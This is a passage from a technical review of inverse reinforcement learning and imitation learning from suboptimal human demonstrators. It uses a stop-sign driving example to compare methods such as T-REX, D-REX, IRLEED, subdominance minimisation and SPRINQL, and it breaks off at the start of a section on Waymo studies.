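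One study tested its method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The error was measured as how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward function. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of a maximum-entropy method barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned from them to rate answers. With all five demonstrators, it rated the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 75 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent.

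In both experiments the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge, so one could make up for what another lacked. The same might be true of drivers when one handles an awkward merge well and another is careful near schools. But if nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, adding more drivers brings little new information. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance. For driving, that check would require a separate standard of good driving.

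### Watching someone learn

People may also act badly because they are still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards the learner receives. They assume that the learner will eventually act well, rather than that the learner already does.

In one version, the learner only has to be "no-regret", which means that the average reward it loses per decision shrinks towards zero. When the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer can do almost as well by always guessing that the learner's last action is the best. If the learner loses 100 points in total over 10,000 decisions, the observer's guesses lose at most 101.

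An observer cannot in general learn how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who always takes the same action. For example, a driver who always stops might value stopping at 1 and rolling at 0, or might value both equally, and watching the driver would never reveal which.

In the other version, the learner is noisily rational at every step but acts on an estimate of the rewards that gradually becomes correct. The observer infers the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, as in the stop-sign example. The observer's average error shrinks towards zero as long as every action keeps a reasonable chance of occurring and the observer already knows how reliably the learner picks the action that seems better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that perfectly noisily rational behaviour would require a person to estimate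 every reward exactly, which real people cannot do.

The result shows that an observer can still infer drivers' goals despite their early mistakes, but it does not solve the problem of lasting habits. At the stop sign, the observer would still conclude that the drivers prefer rolling. Drivers notice every day that rolling through saves them a few seconds, but if it causes a crash once in 10,000 times, someone who passes the junction twice a day would expect one crash in almost 14 years. A driver is unlikely to learn the true risk from experience at that rate.

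### When the recording makes a good driver look careless

An observer who allows for human error can also find errors where there are none. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, even though every patient received the right treatment.

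The same could be true at the stop sign, where the 20 drivers who stopped may have heard a siren that the car's sensors did not record. All 100 drivers might then have acted well by their own standards, and the stops that the noisily rational model treats as slips would be the correct response to the siren.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the experts to have acted almost optimally. They first fit one reward function to all the recordings. They then keep that function fixed and give each recording its own smallest additions to the reward that make the actions look close to optimal. The estimate is the total size of these additions.

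In simulated navigation tasks, a signal indicated to the expert whether to go left or right, but the recordings contained only positions. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) predicted 67.9 percent of the actions correctly where the paths divided, and the additions raised this to 99.6 percent. The average size of the additions was 1.2 for one decision, 1.1 when one signal governed two decisions, and 2.7 when two independent signals did. Their size therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, not the number of decisions.

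The team also used real records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care. The additions averaged 13.66 when the program was given only the time, and 5.63 when it was given all the recorded features. With all the features, the additions improved predictions from 63 to 89 percent. The program fits the additions to the same actions it then predicts, so this improvement is not evidence that the clinicians were right. Benac and colleagues assume that experts are near-optimal, so a clinician's mistake would also increase the estimate.

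Better recording can test part of this explanation for driving. An engineer could add microphones and check whether sirens predict the stops. If they do, the stops that looked random were responses to sirens.

Drivers sometimes lack information because they chose not to look for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models people who weigh the benefit of observing more against the effort of paying attention. It derives inequalities that can be satisfied if and only if a person's choices fit this model, and the solutions give a range of possible goals and of how much effort attention takes. A driver who doesn't glance down an empty side road may be saving effort, but that does not make the decision safe.

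A driver's beliefs are harder to record than a siren. Rawat and Rust point out that many IRL methods assume people's beliefs match the true probabilities, including methods that never model those probabilities explicitly. They also find little work on whether suboptimal behaviour comes from false beliefs or from an inability to work out the best action.

Beliefs can sometimes be inferred when the goal is already known. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis that assumes a server wants only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of servers' beliefs, the directions of their serves then reveal how they think each serve affects their chances of winning. The research attributes their suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

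The same reasoning would work for the driver who underestimates the danger of rolling through. If an observer learned from some other source how much this driver values the saved time and fears a crash, the observer could infer from the recordings how likely the driver thinks a crash is. The driver's estimate is a tenth of the true chance, so the observer could tell that the driver rolls through because of a mistake about danger, not a lack of concern for safety.

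## Experiments with demonstrators whose goals and errors are known

Researchers cannot observe a real driver's reward function in a recording, but they can write one for a simulated driver. They also choose the simulated driver's error, such as planning only three steps ahead. They then use an inference method to estimate the reward function from the simulated behaviour. Because they know the true reward function, they can measure how much the estimate differs from it, or how much reward a machine loses by acting on the estimate.

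Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain why experimenters cannot easily replace the simulated driver with a person. An experimenter cannot choose a person's errors, and people make a mixture of them, including some that nobody has described yet. The experimenter also has no true reward function to compare with the inferred one. Asking people for their reward function does not solve this, because the same biases may affect their answers.

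### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who give in to temptation. In their model, a person values a reward $d$ steps away at $1/(1+kd)$ of what it would be worth immediately, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. This rule, called hyperbolic discounting, can make preferences reverse as a reward gets close. Someone may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but take the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day arrives.

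In one set of examples, a person walks around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. A "naive" walker sets off for the café, passes a donut shop and goes in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The observer calculates which combinations of walker type, tastes, impatience, noise and false beliefs about which shops are open best explain the walks.

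In one example, the walker ends up at a donut shop on two trips out of three. An observer that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. An observer that didn't inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues checked their model against 50 people who saw the same trips, and 54 percent chose the café as the walker's preference, which is close to an even split. Agreement between people and a model also doesn't show that either is right, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

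In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used known rewards to study demonstrators with false beliefs about what their actions do. A simulated user tried to reach a target on a 7-by-7 grid where the direction buttons were scrambled, so that "left" might move the user down. The user planned well but believed the buttons worked normally. Maximum-entropy IRL, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the reward.

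Reddy and colleagues then used the user's behaviour on tasks with known targets to infer what the user believed each button did. They used those beliefs to interpret behaviour when the target was unknown, and recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this one, which fits the argument that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Even with known rewards, a single task is not enough to identify the user's beliefs, because a belief that every button leads straight to the target would explain anything the user did.

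The team also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used. The researchers had set the goal, so they knew what the players were trying to do. The players often crashed, and their actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. Software then replaced each command with one that would produce, in the real game, the effect the player seemed to expect. The rate of successful landings rose significantly, and players' average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

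This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. The assisted craft flew 30 percent more slowly, which could also help someone who understood the physics but reacted late. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know how something works and still plan with a simpler version of it. If a driver skidded on ice, it would be similarly unclear whether they misunderstood how the car would handle or made some other error, such as reacting late.

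### Learning the error from data

An observer might not know in advance what kind of error to look for. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a neural network as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the demonstrator's behaviour. The program can then keep the network fixed and search for the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour on other maps.

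Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally. Two discounted hyperbolically, like the naive and sophisticated walkers, and one looked only a few steps ahead. Another overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and another underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version, making 12 in all.

Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. One learning method was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the remaining 1,000. A second, given no rewards, started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by planning optimally with the inferred rewards, averaged over the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

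| How the observer models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal, network planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumes noisily rational, network planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assumes near-optimal, exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

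Both learning methods did better on average than either fixed assumption. The observer that assumed optimality was misled far more by noise than by the biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator without noise usually still reached the best square, and that knowing this square was almost enough to do well. Knowing the destination is less useful in driving, because it doesn't reveal how much the driver values a full stop on the way.

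The last row shows what the observer lost by using a neural network, which plans only approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98 percent, compared with 86 to 89 percent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for the demonstrators without noise, but for the noisy ones the exact planner did much worse than the learned planners because it assumed almost no noise.

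Another of their results shows that a method can predict behavior successfully without learning the goals behind it. When the method without known rewards did not start from an optimal planner, it recovered less than 3 percent of the reward, but it predicted the demonstrators' moves on new maps better than the other versions did. For the optimal demonstrator, its accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner.

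Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, later replaced the planner with a network that learns directly from examples which reward function goes with which behaviour. It recovered nearly all the reward on the same kind of grids. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to move an object to a goal, using demonstrations in which the arm only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards still covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards, while ordinary imitation made no progress.

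In related tests, a consistent error did less damage than heavy noise. If an arm always misses in the same way, an observer who has learned the pattern can infer the target. But the method needs many examples of behaviour paired with true rewards (1,280 tasks in the main tests), and the examples must come from the same kind of demonstrator it will later be used on. To use it on drivers, someone would first have to find out what many drivers wanted.

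### When an error is informative

Chan and colleagues modelled eight kinds of error by changing parts of the equation for $Q^*$. For example, a lower $\gamma$ makes a person short-sighted, and inflating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic. They tested these on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. When the observer knew the exact error, seven of the eight kinds could, at the right strength, reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

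An optimal driver who always stops doesn't reveal how much they value a full stop over rolling through. But if two drivers are noisily rational with $\beta=1$, and one values a full stop 1 more than rolling through while the other values it 5 more, they stop 73 and 99 percent of the time, so an observer who knows $\beta$ can tell them apart. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result, that a person's tradeoff between two kinds of mistake is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain.

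Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated lane change. The driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer typically gave the true weight a probability of 25 percent, the same as guessing. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the probability rose to 50 percent, because those with a strong preference for speed revealed it by leaving the road to overtake the car in front. A policy cloned from their driving would leave the road too.

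This benefit depends on knowing the error. An observer that treated biased people as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The observer concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In many of the tests, an observer that assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

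More recent work also models the bias. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, found that a program that adapted to a simulated partner's unknown attitude to risk coordinated better than one that treated the partner as rational. For human feedback on language models, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the assumed rationality with the response instead of using one value for everyone.

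### Drivers who overlook things

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual problem by treating the driver's goal as known and inferring the error, a tendency to overlook certain objects on the road.

The simulated car drives up a small grid. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for hitting a wall or a parked car, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone. It also loses 1 point for each forward move and 2 for each diagonal move. Ice carries no penalty, but the car has a 40 percent chance of slipping sideways on it, possibly into something else.

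At the start of each drive, the driver selects a set $C$ of objects to notice, then plans optimally as if nothing else were there. The probability of selecting a set is

$$P(C\mid s) \propto \exp\Big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big).$$

$V(s,\pi_C)$ is the reward the driver can actually expect from a plan based on $C$. The term $|C|$ is a penalty of one point of mental effort for each object noticed. For each type of object $i$ (ice, cones or parked cars), $n_i(C)$ is the number of those objects in $C$ and $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias. A negative bias makes the driver tend to overlook that type. In one scene, a driver with a bias of −10 for ice crosses one icy patch but avoids another. With a bias of −100, the driver crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

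Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and drew each driver's three biases at random between −50 and 50. Each driver drove through each of 25 scenes five times, and a program searched for the three biases that made these 125 drives most probable. The estimates were close to the true values for ice and cones across a wide range, but less accurate for parked cars.

The difference is that a driver has a much stronger reason to notice a parked car than a cone. If overlooking a car loses the driver 100 points on average, noticing it is worth 99 points after subtracting the effort, and still worth 49 to a driver with a bias of −50. Drivers with biases of −50 and +50 therefore both notice the car almost every time, and their drives look the same. Overlooking a cone loses only about 10 points, so a bias of −50 changes what the driver does.

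The recordings therefore contain the least information about the oversights that would do the most harm. This is partly reassuring within the model, because a bias that never changes the driving causes no crashes in those scenes. But the simulated driver uses the true consequences of missing something to decide whether to notice it, which a real driver cannot do for a child they have not seen.

The team also compared their method with standard IRL in one scene, using 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave IRL the true rewards and let it add a reward for driving on ice, since a driver who doesn't notice ice can look like one who enjoys it. IRL could also adjust the driver's noise and discounting. The original driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often. The driver that IRL inferred mostly crossed only one of them, drove more erratically, and sometimes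 failed to reach the goal.

Banerjee and colleagues chose this scene to show that such a failure is possible, so their result gives little evidence of how common it is. The attention model was bound to fit well because it had generated the drives. IRL could add rewards only for ice, whereas an unrestricted reward function can fit any driving.

A larger test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which a car had to yield, merge or change lanes among other traffic. The dataset contains the cars' movements but not the drivers' actions, so a pretrained driving program controlled the car while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The test therefore did not infer the biases of the people or software that had driven the recorded cars. On each drive, the program could see only one other vehicle. Three biases influenced which one it saw, based on its position, its heading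 and whether it was approaching.

The method reliably recovered these biases for 215 simulated drivers, using 80 nine-second drives from each. Using more than these 12 minutes of driving improved the results little. A real driver would probably require more data, because the observer in this test knew the reward, the three possible biases and the process that generated the behaviour. The simulated drivers also never shifted their attention during a drive. Banerjee and colleagues call testing the method on human behaviour an important next step.

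### Giving real people a goal

Experiments with simulated demonstrators can show which errors mislead an observer and whether modelling those errors helps. Because the researchers choose the errors, these experiments cannot identify the ones real drivers make. Experiments that assign goals to real people, such as the Lunar Lander study, come closer to doing so.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug. The participants knew they should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. When someone's demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances, a robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or wasn't thinking about it. The same ambiguity arises when a driver leaves varying gaps while passing parked cars.

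Merker and colleagues had the robot name the objective it was unsure about and ask for more demonstrations. The program then gave that objective more weight when learning from them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward rose by 0.021 on average. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explaining why, and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned before asking. The differences are statistically clear but small.

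Although nobody assigns drivers a goal on a public road, researchers could similarly tell people in a driving simulator to obey every stop sign. If the participants accepted that goal, rolling through a sign would be an error by their own standards.

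## Methods that rank or weight imperfect demonstrations

An engineer using ordinary road recordings cannot tell the drivers what to aim for, but may know that some drives are better than others or that some drivers are more reliable. Several methods use this knowledge to train a policy that drives better than the average demonstrator, and sometimes better than the best one. A policy trained by plain copying can also outperform the demonstrators, but only where their mistakes differ enough to cancel out. Most of these methods need some information beyond the recordings, and that information determines whether they can correct a habit that nearly every driver shares.

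### Learning from which run was better

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which infers a reward function from runs that someone has ranked. A neural network gives each situation $s$ a reward $r(s)$, and a run's total is the sum over the situations it passes through. For every pair in which the judge preferred run $\tau_j$ to run $\tau_i$, training reduces the penalty

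$$-\log\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i} r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)} .$$

The penalty is 0.69 when the two totals are equal, 0.31 when the preferred run leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. The fraction is the noisily rational formula with $\beta=1$, applied to the person comparing the runs instead of the driver. The drivers can therefore drive poorly, as long as the person comparing the runs usually picks the better one.

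Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest total reward, and that policy may behave unlike any recorded driver. Suppose three drivers cross a stop line at 20, 15 and 10 km/h, and the judge ranks slower crossings higher. If the network learns that reward rises steadily as speed falls, the best policy stops at the line, although no driver did. Because all three drivers got across the junction, the ranking contains no evidence that getting across matters, so the car might never move again.

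Something similar happened in Pong, one of the eight Atari games in the main tests. The learned reward favoured long matches that neither side clearly won. For each game, the team took 12 runs from a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. T-REX beat the best of these runs in seven of the eight games. In the racing game Enduro, it scored 587 against the best run's 84, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. These results come from the best of three training attempts.

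Ranking runs by their true scores is unusually accurate. When Brown and colleagues instead paid people to compare videos of the runs, the majority judgments matched the true order for 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The team also used true scores to rank runs by novice human players, and T-REX beat the best human run in three of five games.

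In a simulated hopping task, the method tolerated up to about 15 percent wrong comparisons, but the team created these errors by swapping runs at random. A judge who shares the drivers' habits would make systematic errors. In the invented stop-sign example, where 80 of 100 drivers roll through, a judge who puts the law first would teach the network to value full stops, while one who thinks stopping at an empty junction is silly would teach it to value rolling through. If all 100 drivers rolled through at the same speed, no ranking of their approaches could reveal the value of a stop.

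The team also tried ranking runs by date, assuming that a learner improves over time, and mostly got results comparable to those with true rankings. Applied to a new driver's data, this method would reward steadier steering, but also any bad habits the driver picked up after passing the driving test.

### Making rankings out of noise

D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), ranks runs without a judge. It first clones the demonstrations, then degrades the clone by replacing each action with a random one with probability $\epsilon$. It records runs at several values of $\epsilon$, ranks the less noisy runs above the noisier ones, and trains T-REX on these rankings. This requires only that the demonstrator be better than random and that more noise make the clone worse. For example, if random steering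 takes a car off the road, the network learns to assign higher reward to staying on it.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, though in one of them, the game Q\*bert, it did so through a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In the simulated hopping task, D-REX averaged 2,072 points, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration. GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can hardly distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, scored higher, at 2,700. In Enduro, D-REX scored 248, compared with 134 for the best demonstration and 62 for GAIL.

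A clone that learns from the stop-sign data and samples its actions rolls through 80 percent of the time, and a fully random driver with the same two options rolls through half the time. If one approach by each is paired, the clone rolls and the random driver stops in 40 percent of pairs, and the reverse happens in 10 percent. The automatic ranking always favours the clone, so the penalty is smallest when rolling is worth $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ more than stopping, which is the same preference that the noisily rational observer inferred. The ranking adds no judgement about the drivers' shared habit, because the program derived the ranking from that habit.

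Brown and colleagues also prove that a few comparisons can rule out most candidate reward functions. Each comparison rules out some of them, and seven would be enough to rule out 99 percent if they ruled out candidates at random. Real comparisons don't, so even thousands of comparisons between drivers who all treat stop signs alike would leave the value of a full stop undetermined.

### Estimating how reliable each driver is

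Instead of ranking every run, an engineer can try to learn how much each recorded action deserves to count. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, give each pair of situation and action a weight $c(s,a)$, which they call its confidence. The method solves two problems together:

$$\theta^*(c)=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a)\,L_{\text{in}}(s,a;\theta)\big],\qquad c^*=\arg\min_c\ L_{\text{out}}\big(\theta^*(c)\big).$$

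The inner loss $L_{\text{in}}$ measures how well a model with parameters $\theta$ imitates the weighted recordings. The outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ measures how well the resulting model agrees with a small set of ranked runs. The program increases an action's weight if doing so would improve that agreement. In practice, it alternates between one small step to reduce $L_{\text{in}}$ and one to reduce $L_{\text{out}}$.

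In one test, a simulated arm reached for a target. The 200 demonstrations came equally from five policies, ranging from worse than random to optimal, and the program received rankings for only ten of them (5 percent). Zhang and colleagues found that their method earned more reward than T-REX, the closest competitor, which had received the same rankings ($p\approx0.000005$). The lead over the closest competitor was also statistically significant on a real robot arm that moved a bottle past an obstacle ($p=0.02$), but not on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot ($p=0.14$).

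A ranked set this small could easily miss a rare good action. If someone ranked five of the 100 approaches to the stop sign, picked at random, the chance that none of the five showed a full stop would be 32 percent. The weights also change only how much each recorded action counts, so they cannot add a stop that no driver made.

IRLEED, from Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, needs no rankings, only a record of who drove when. It supposes that all drivers share a true reward function $R$, but that driver $i$ acts on a distorted version, $R+b_i$, and does so with precision $\beta_i$:

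$$P_i(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a;\,R+b_i)\big).$$

The bias $b_i$ represents systematic error, and the precision $\beta_i$ represents random error. A driver with low precision is erratic in everything, while a driver with a bias may be consistent but differ from the others in one respect, such as rolling through stop signs. Training adjusts $R$, the biases and the precisions together until the predicted features of each person's driving match the recorded ones. Precise drivers have more influence on $R$. This helps if they are careful, but a driver who rolls through every stop sign is also precise and therefore also has more influence.

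Behaviour depends on the sum $R+b_i$, so the program could set $R$ to zero and attribute each driver's behaviour entirely to a private bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising the squared size of the biases. Suppose three equally precise drivers act as if rolling were worth 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4 more than stopping. The penalty is smallest when $R$ is the average, 1.4, and the biases are −1, 0 and 1, whose squares add up to 2. If all three drivers actually value stopping 1 more than rolling but share a strong habit of rolling, the correct biases are 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4, whose squares add up to 19.3. IRLEED would therefore wrongly include the shared habit in the drivers' goal.

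The experiments did not test this case. In the largest set, five simulated people moved around a grid with biases drawn at random around zero, the kind that IRLEED can remove. IRLEED earned 30 percent more on average than maximum-entropy IRL. Beliaev and Pedarsani also say they cannot guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

In the game Space Invaders, IRLEED learned from a mixture of runs by an expert program and runs by skilled human players. It scored 910 on the mixture, compared with 768 on the program's runs alone and only 123 on the human runs alone. The same algorithm without the bias and precision terms scored 755 on the mixture. The human recordings had different colours and frame rates from the simulated game, so IRLEED's higher score on the mixture may reflect tolerance of mismatched recordings more than tolerance of human error.

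### One question to an expert

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes recorded drivers with different skills as its motivating example, although its experiments use simulated robots. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same two ways of acting, one good and one poor, in different and unknown proportions. A network learns to predict which demonstrator an action came from. The program can use these predictions to sort the actions into two groups, because good actions come disproportionately from one end of the range of demonstrators and poor actions from the other.

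The sorting does not show which group is good, so an expert judges five actions, and the program swaps the groups' labels if most of the five were labeled wrong. Pan and colleagues found that having the expert judge one action worked about as well. At the stop sign, if some drivers halt more often than others, the method could in principle separate the halts from the rolls. One correct answer from the expert would then identify the halts as good, even though most drivers roll. If all drivers rolled equally often, the method could not separate halts from rolls.

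In tests with six simulated demonstrators, the first stage identified good actions more accurately when the demonstrators differed more. When their share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 percent, almost every action it labelled good was good. When the range was only 5 to 15 percent, between 43 and 79 percent of those labels were right, depending on the task. A second stage, in which the policy practises in the simulator while the program revises the labels, raised this to between 88 and 99.9 percent. On the Ant robot, the final policy scored 5,932, while the demonstrations averaged 1,816.

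That is a strong result from data in which nine out of ten actions were poor, but the team had given the program the correct share of good actions, 10 percent. When they set the share to 20 percent, the reward fell to 1,757. Nobody knows this share for real drivers. A single division into good and poor driving also cannot represent real drivers well, because the same person may always stop at stop signs but follow other cars too closely.

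### Better than every driver on every cost

Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, avoid having to decide which drivers are good. The engineer lists costs, such as time and roughness, and the method looks for behaviour that is lower on every one of them than every demonstration. Such behaviour would be better however each driver weighed the costs. It is often impossible, so the method minimises the distance from it, called the subdominance. If the machine's cost of type $k$ is $f_k$ and a driver's is $\tilde f_k$, one version is

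$$\text{subdominance}=\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \alpha_k(f_k-\tilde f_k)+1\big).$$

The 1 is a margin, so equalling the driver is not enough. Training adjusts $\alpha_k$, which sets how much each type of cost matters.

Suppose a fast driver loses 2 seconds at a junction and has a roughness of 6, while a smooth driver loses 6 seconds and has a roughness of 2. If both values of $\alpha_k$ are 1, four possible machines compare as follows.

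| Machine | Seconds lost | Roughness | Subdominance against fast driver | Against smooth driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the fast driver | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Matches the drivers' average | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drives more skilfully | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Beats both by the margin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the car cannot achieve the result in the last row, the third row is the best remaining option. Adding a bad driver who loses 9 seconds with a roughness of 9 would move a method that matches averages to 5.7 on both measures. The car in the third row already beats this driver by more than the margin, so the driver adds nothing to its subdominance and does not influence what it learns.

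Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on data from 20 people, who each moved a computer cursor to 300 targets. They trained on some of the tasks and, on the rest, counted the demonstrations that the learned movement beat on every cost. Their method beat 78 percent of the held-out demonstrations, and maximum-entropy IRL beat 50 percent. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised the result for maximum-entropy IRL to 72 percent at best.

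People may also not be trying to do their best. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) builds on the psychological theory that people facing hard decisions settle for what is good enough. In its model, a run is acceptable to a demonstrator if its cost stays below a threshold. Both the threshold and the weights on the costs may change from one run to the next, for instance when the person gets tired, but the program does not need to learn them. If a machine's subdominance against a run is zero, the machine is at least as good on every listed cost, so the demonstrator must find it acceptable too, provided that the list covers the costs the person cares about. Reinforcement learning trains a policy directly to reduce the subdominance.

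On Lunar Lander, using recordings of inexperienced human players, one version of this method averaged 193 points, compared with 173 for the players. Every rival method, including T-REX, had a negative score. But the other four versions that Shah and colleagues tried scored between −487 and 6.

This method can still reproduce a fault that many drivers share. If the engineer's list has no entry for crossing the line without stopping, the method cannot penalise it. Adding the entry helps only partly. Suppose, ignoring the margin, that a violation counts as one unit of cost and the time a stop takes counts as another. A machine that always stops is slower than the 80 drivers who rolled, so its average subdominance is 0.8. A machine that always rolls commits a violation that the other 20 avoided, so its average is 0.2, and the method therefore selects rolling. The engineer could reverse this by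 making a violation count more than four times as much as the lost time, but would again have to decide how many saved seconds a full stop is worth.

The outcome over a whole trip is better if the machine can make up the time elsewhere, perhaps by setting off more promptly at traffic lights. It could then stop at every sign, arrive no later than the drivers who rolled through, and do better than them on both costs.

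### A few good drives and many poor ones

An engineer may be able to pay a few careful drivers but not enough of them to cover every road. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) designed SPRINQL for this situation. It combines a small set of expert demonstrations with larger sets of lower quality, and it keeps the poorer drives because they still contain information about how the world responds to actions, such as how a car slides on ice. SPRINQL learns entirely from recordings, so training never requires putting an unfinished policy on the road.

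The engineer sorts the recordings into levels, from the best ($i=1$) to the worst, and gives each level a weight $w_i$, with better levels weighing more. The method then looks for a reward function $r$ through

$$\max_r\min_\pi\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[r]-\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[(r-\bar r)^2\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_i$ averages over the recordings at level $i$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}$ over the weighted mixture of all levels. The first two parts are maximum-entropy IRL applied to that mixture. The last part is a penalty that keeps $r$ close to $\bar r$, a reference reward that is higher for actions from better levels. The penalty matters because the expert set contains only a few drives, so averages over it are unreliable. The algorithm maximises a more tractable lower bound on this objective.

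Suppose a careful driver approaches the stop sign five times and stops every time. If these five approaches are added to the original 100, cars still roll through in 76 percent of the combined set. If the careful driver's approaches instead get a total weight of 0.7 and the rest get 0.3, the weighted share falls to 24 percent.

Hoang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on their benchmarks. The Ant experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest how much it can help to know which data are good. When only one action in ten was good, GAIL scored 1,440 when trained on all the data and 5,542 when trained on only the good tenth.

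All of this depends on how the engineer chooses the experts. If rolling through stop signs rarely causes a crash, many drivers with years of crash-free driving could share the habit. If the engineer chose experts by their crash records, SPRINQL would then give the habit the largest weight. Checking the recordings for full stops would identify the careful drivers directly, but an engineer would think to do this only if they already regarded rolling through as a fault.

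## Driving experiments that add rewards, rules or self-play to human data

Engineers who consider a behaviour a fault can penalise it directly, without finding drivers who avoid it. Many experiments on learned driving combine human recordings with penalties for crashing, a score for good driving, or practice in a simulator. These additions usually make the trained system drive better. It is harder to show that they work by correcting the human drivers' faults, because imitation also goes wrong when recordings are scarce or when the system's small errors compound.

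### Two studies at Waymo

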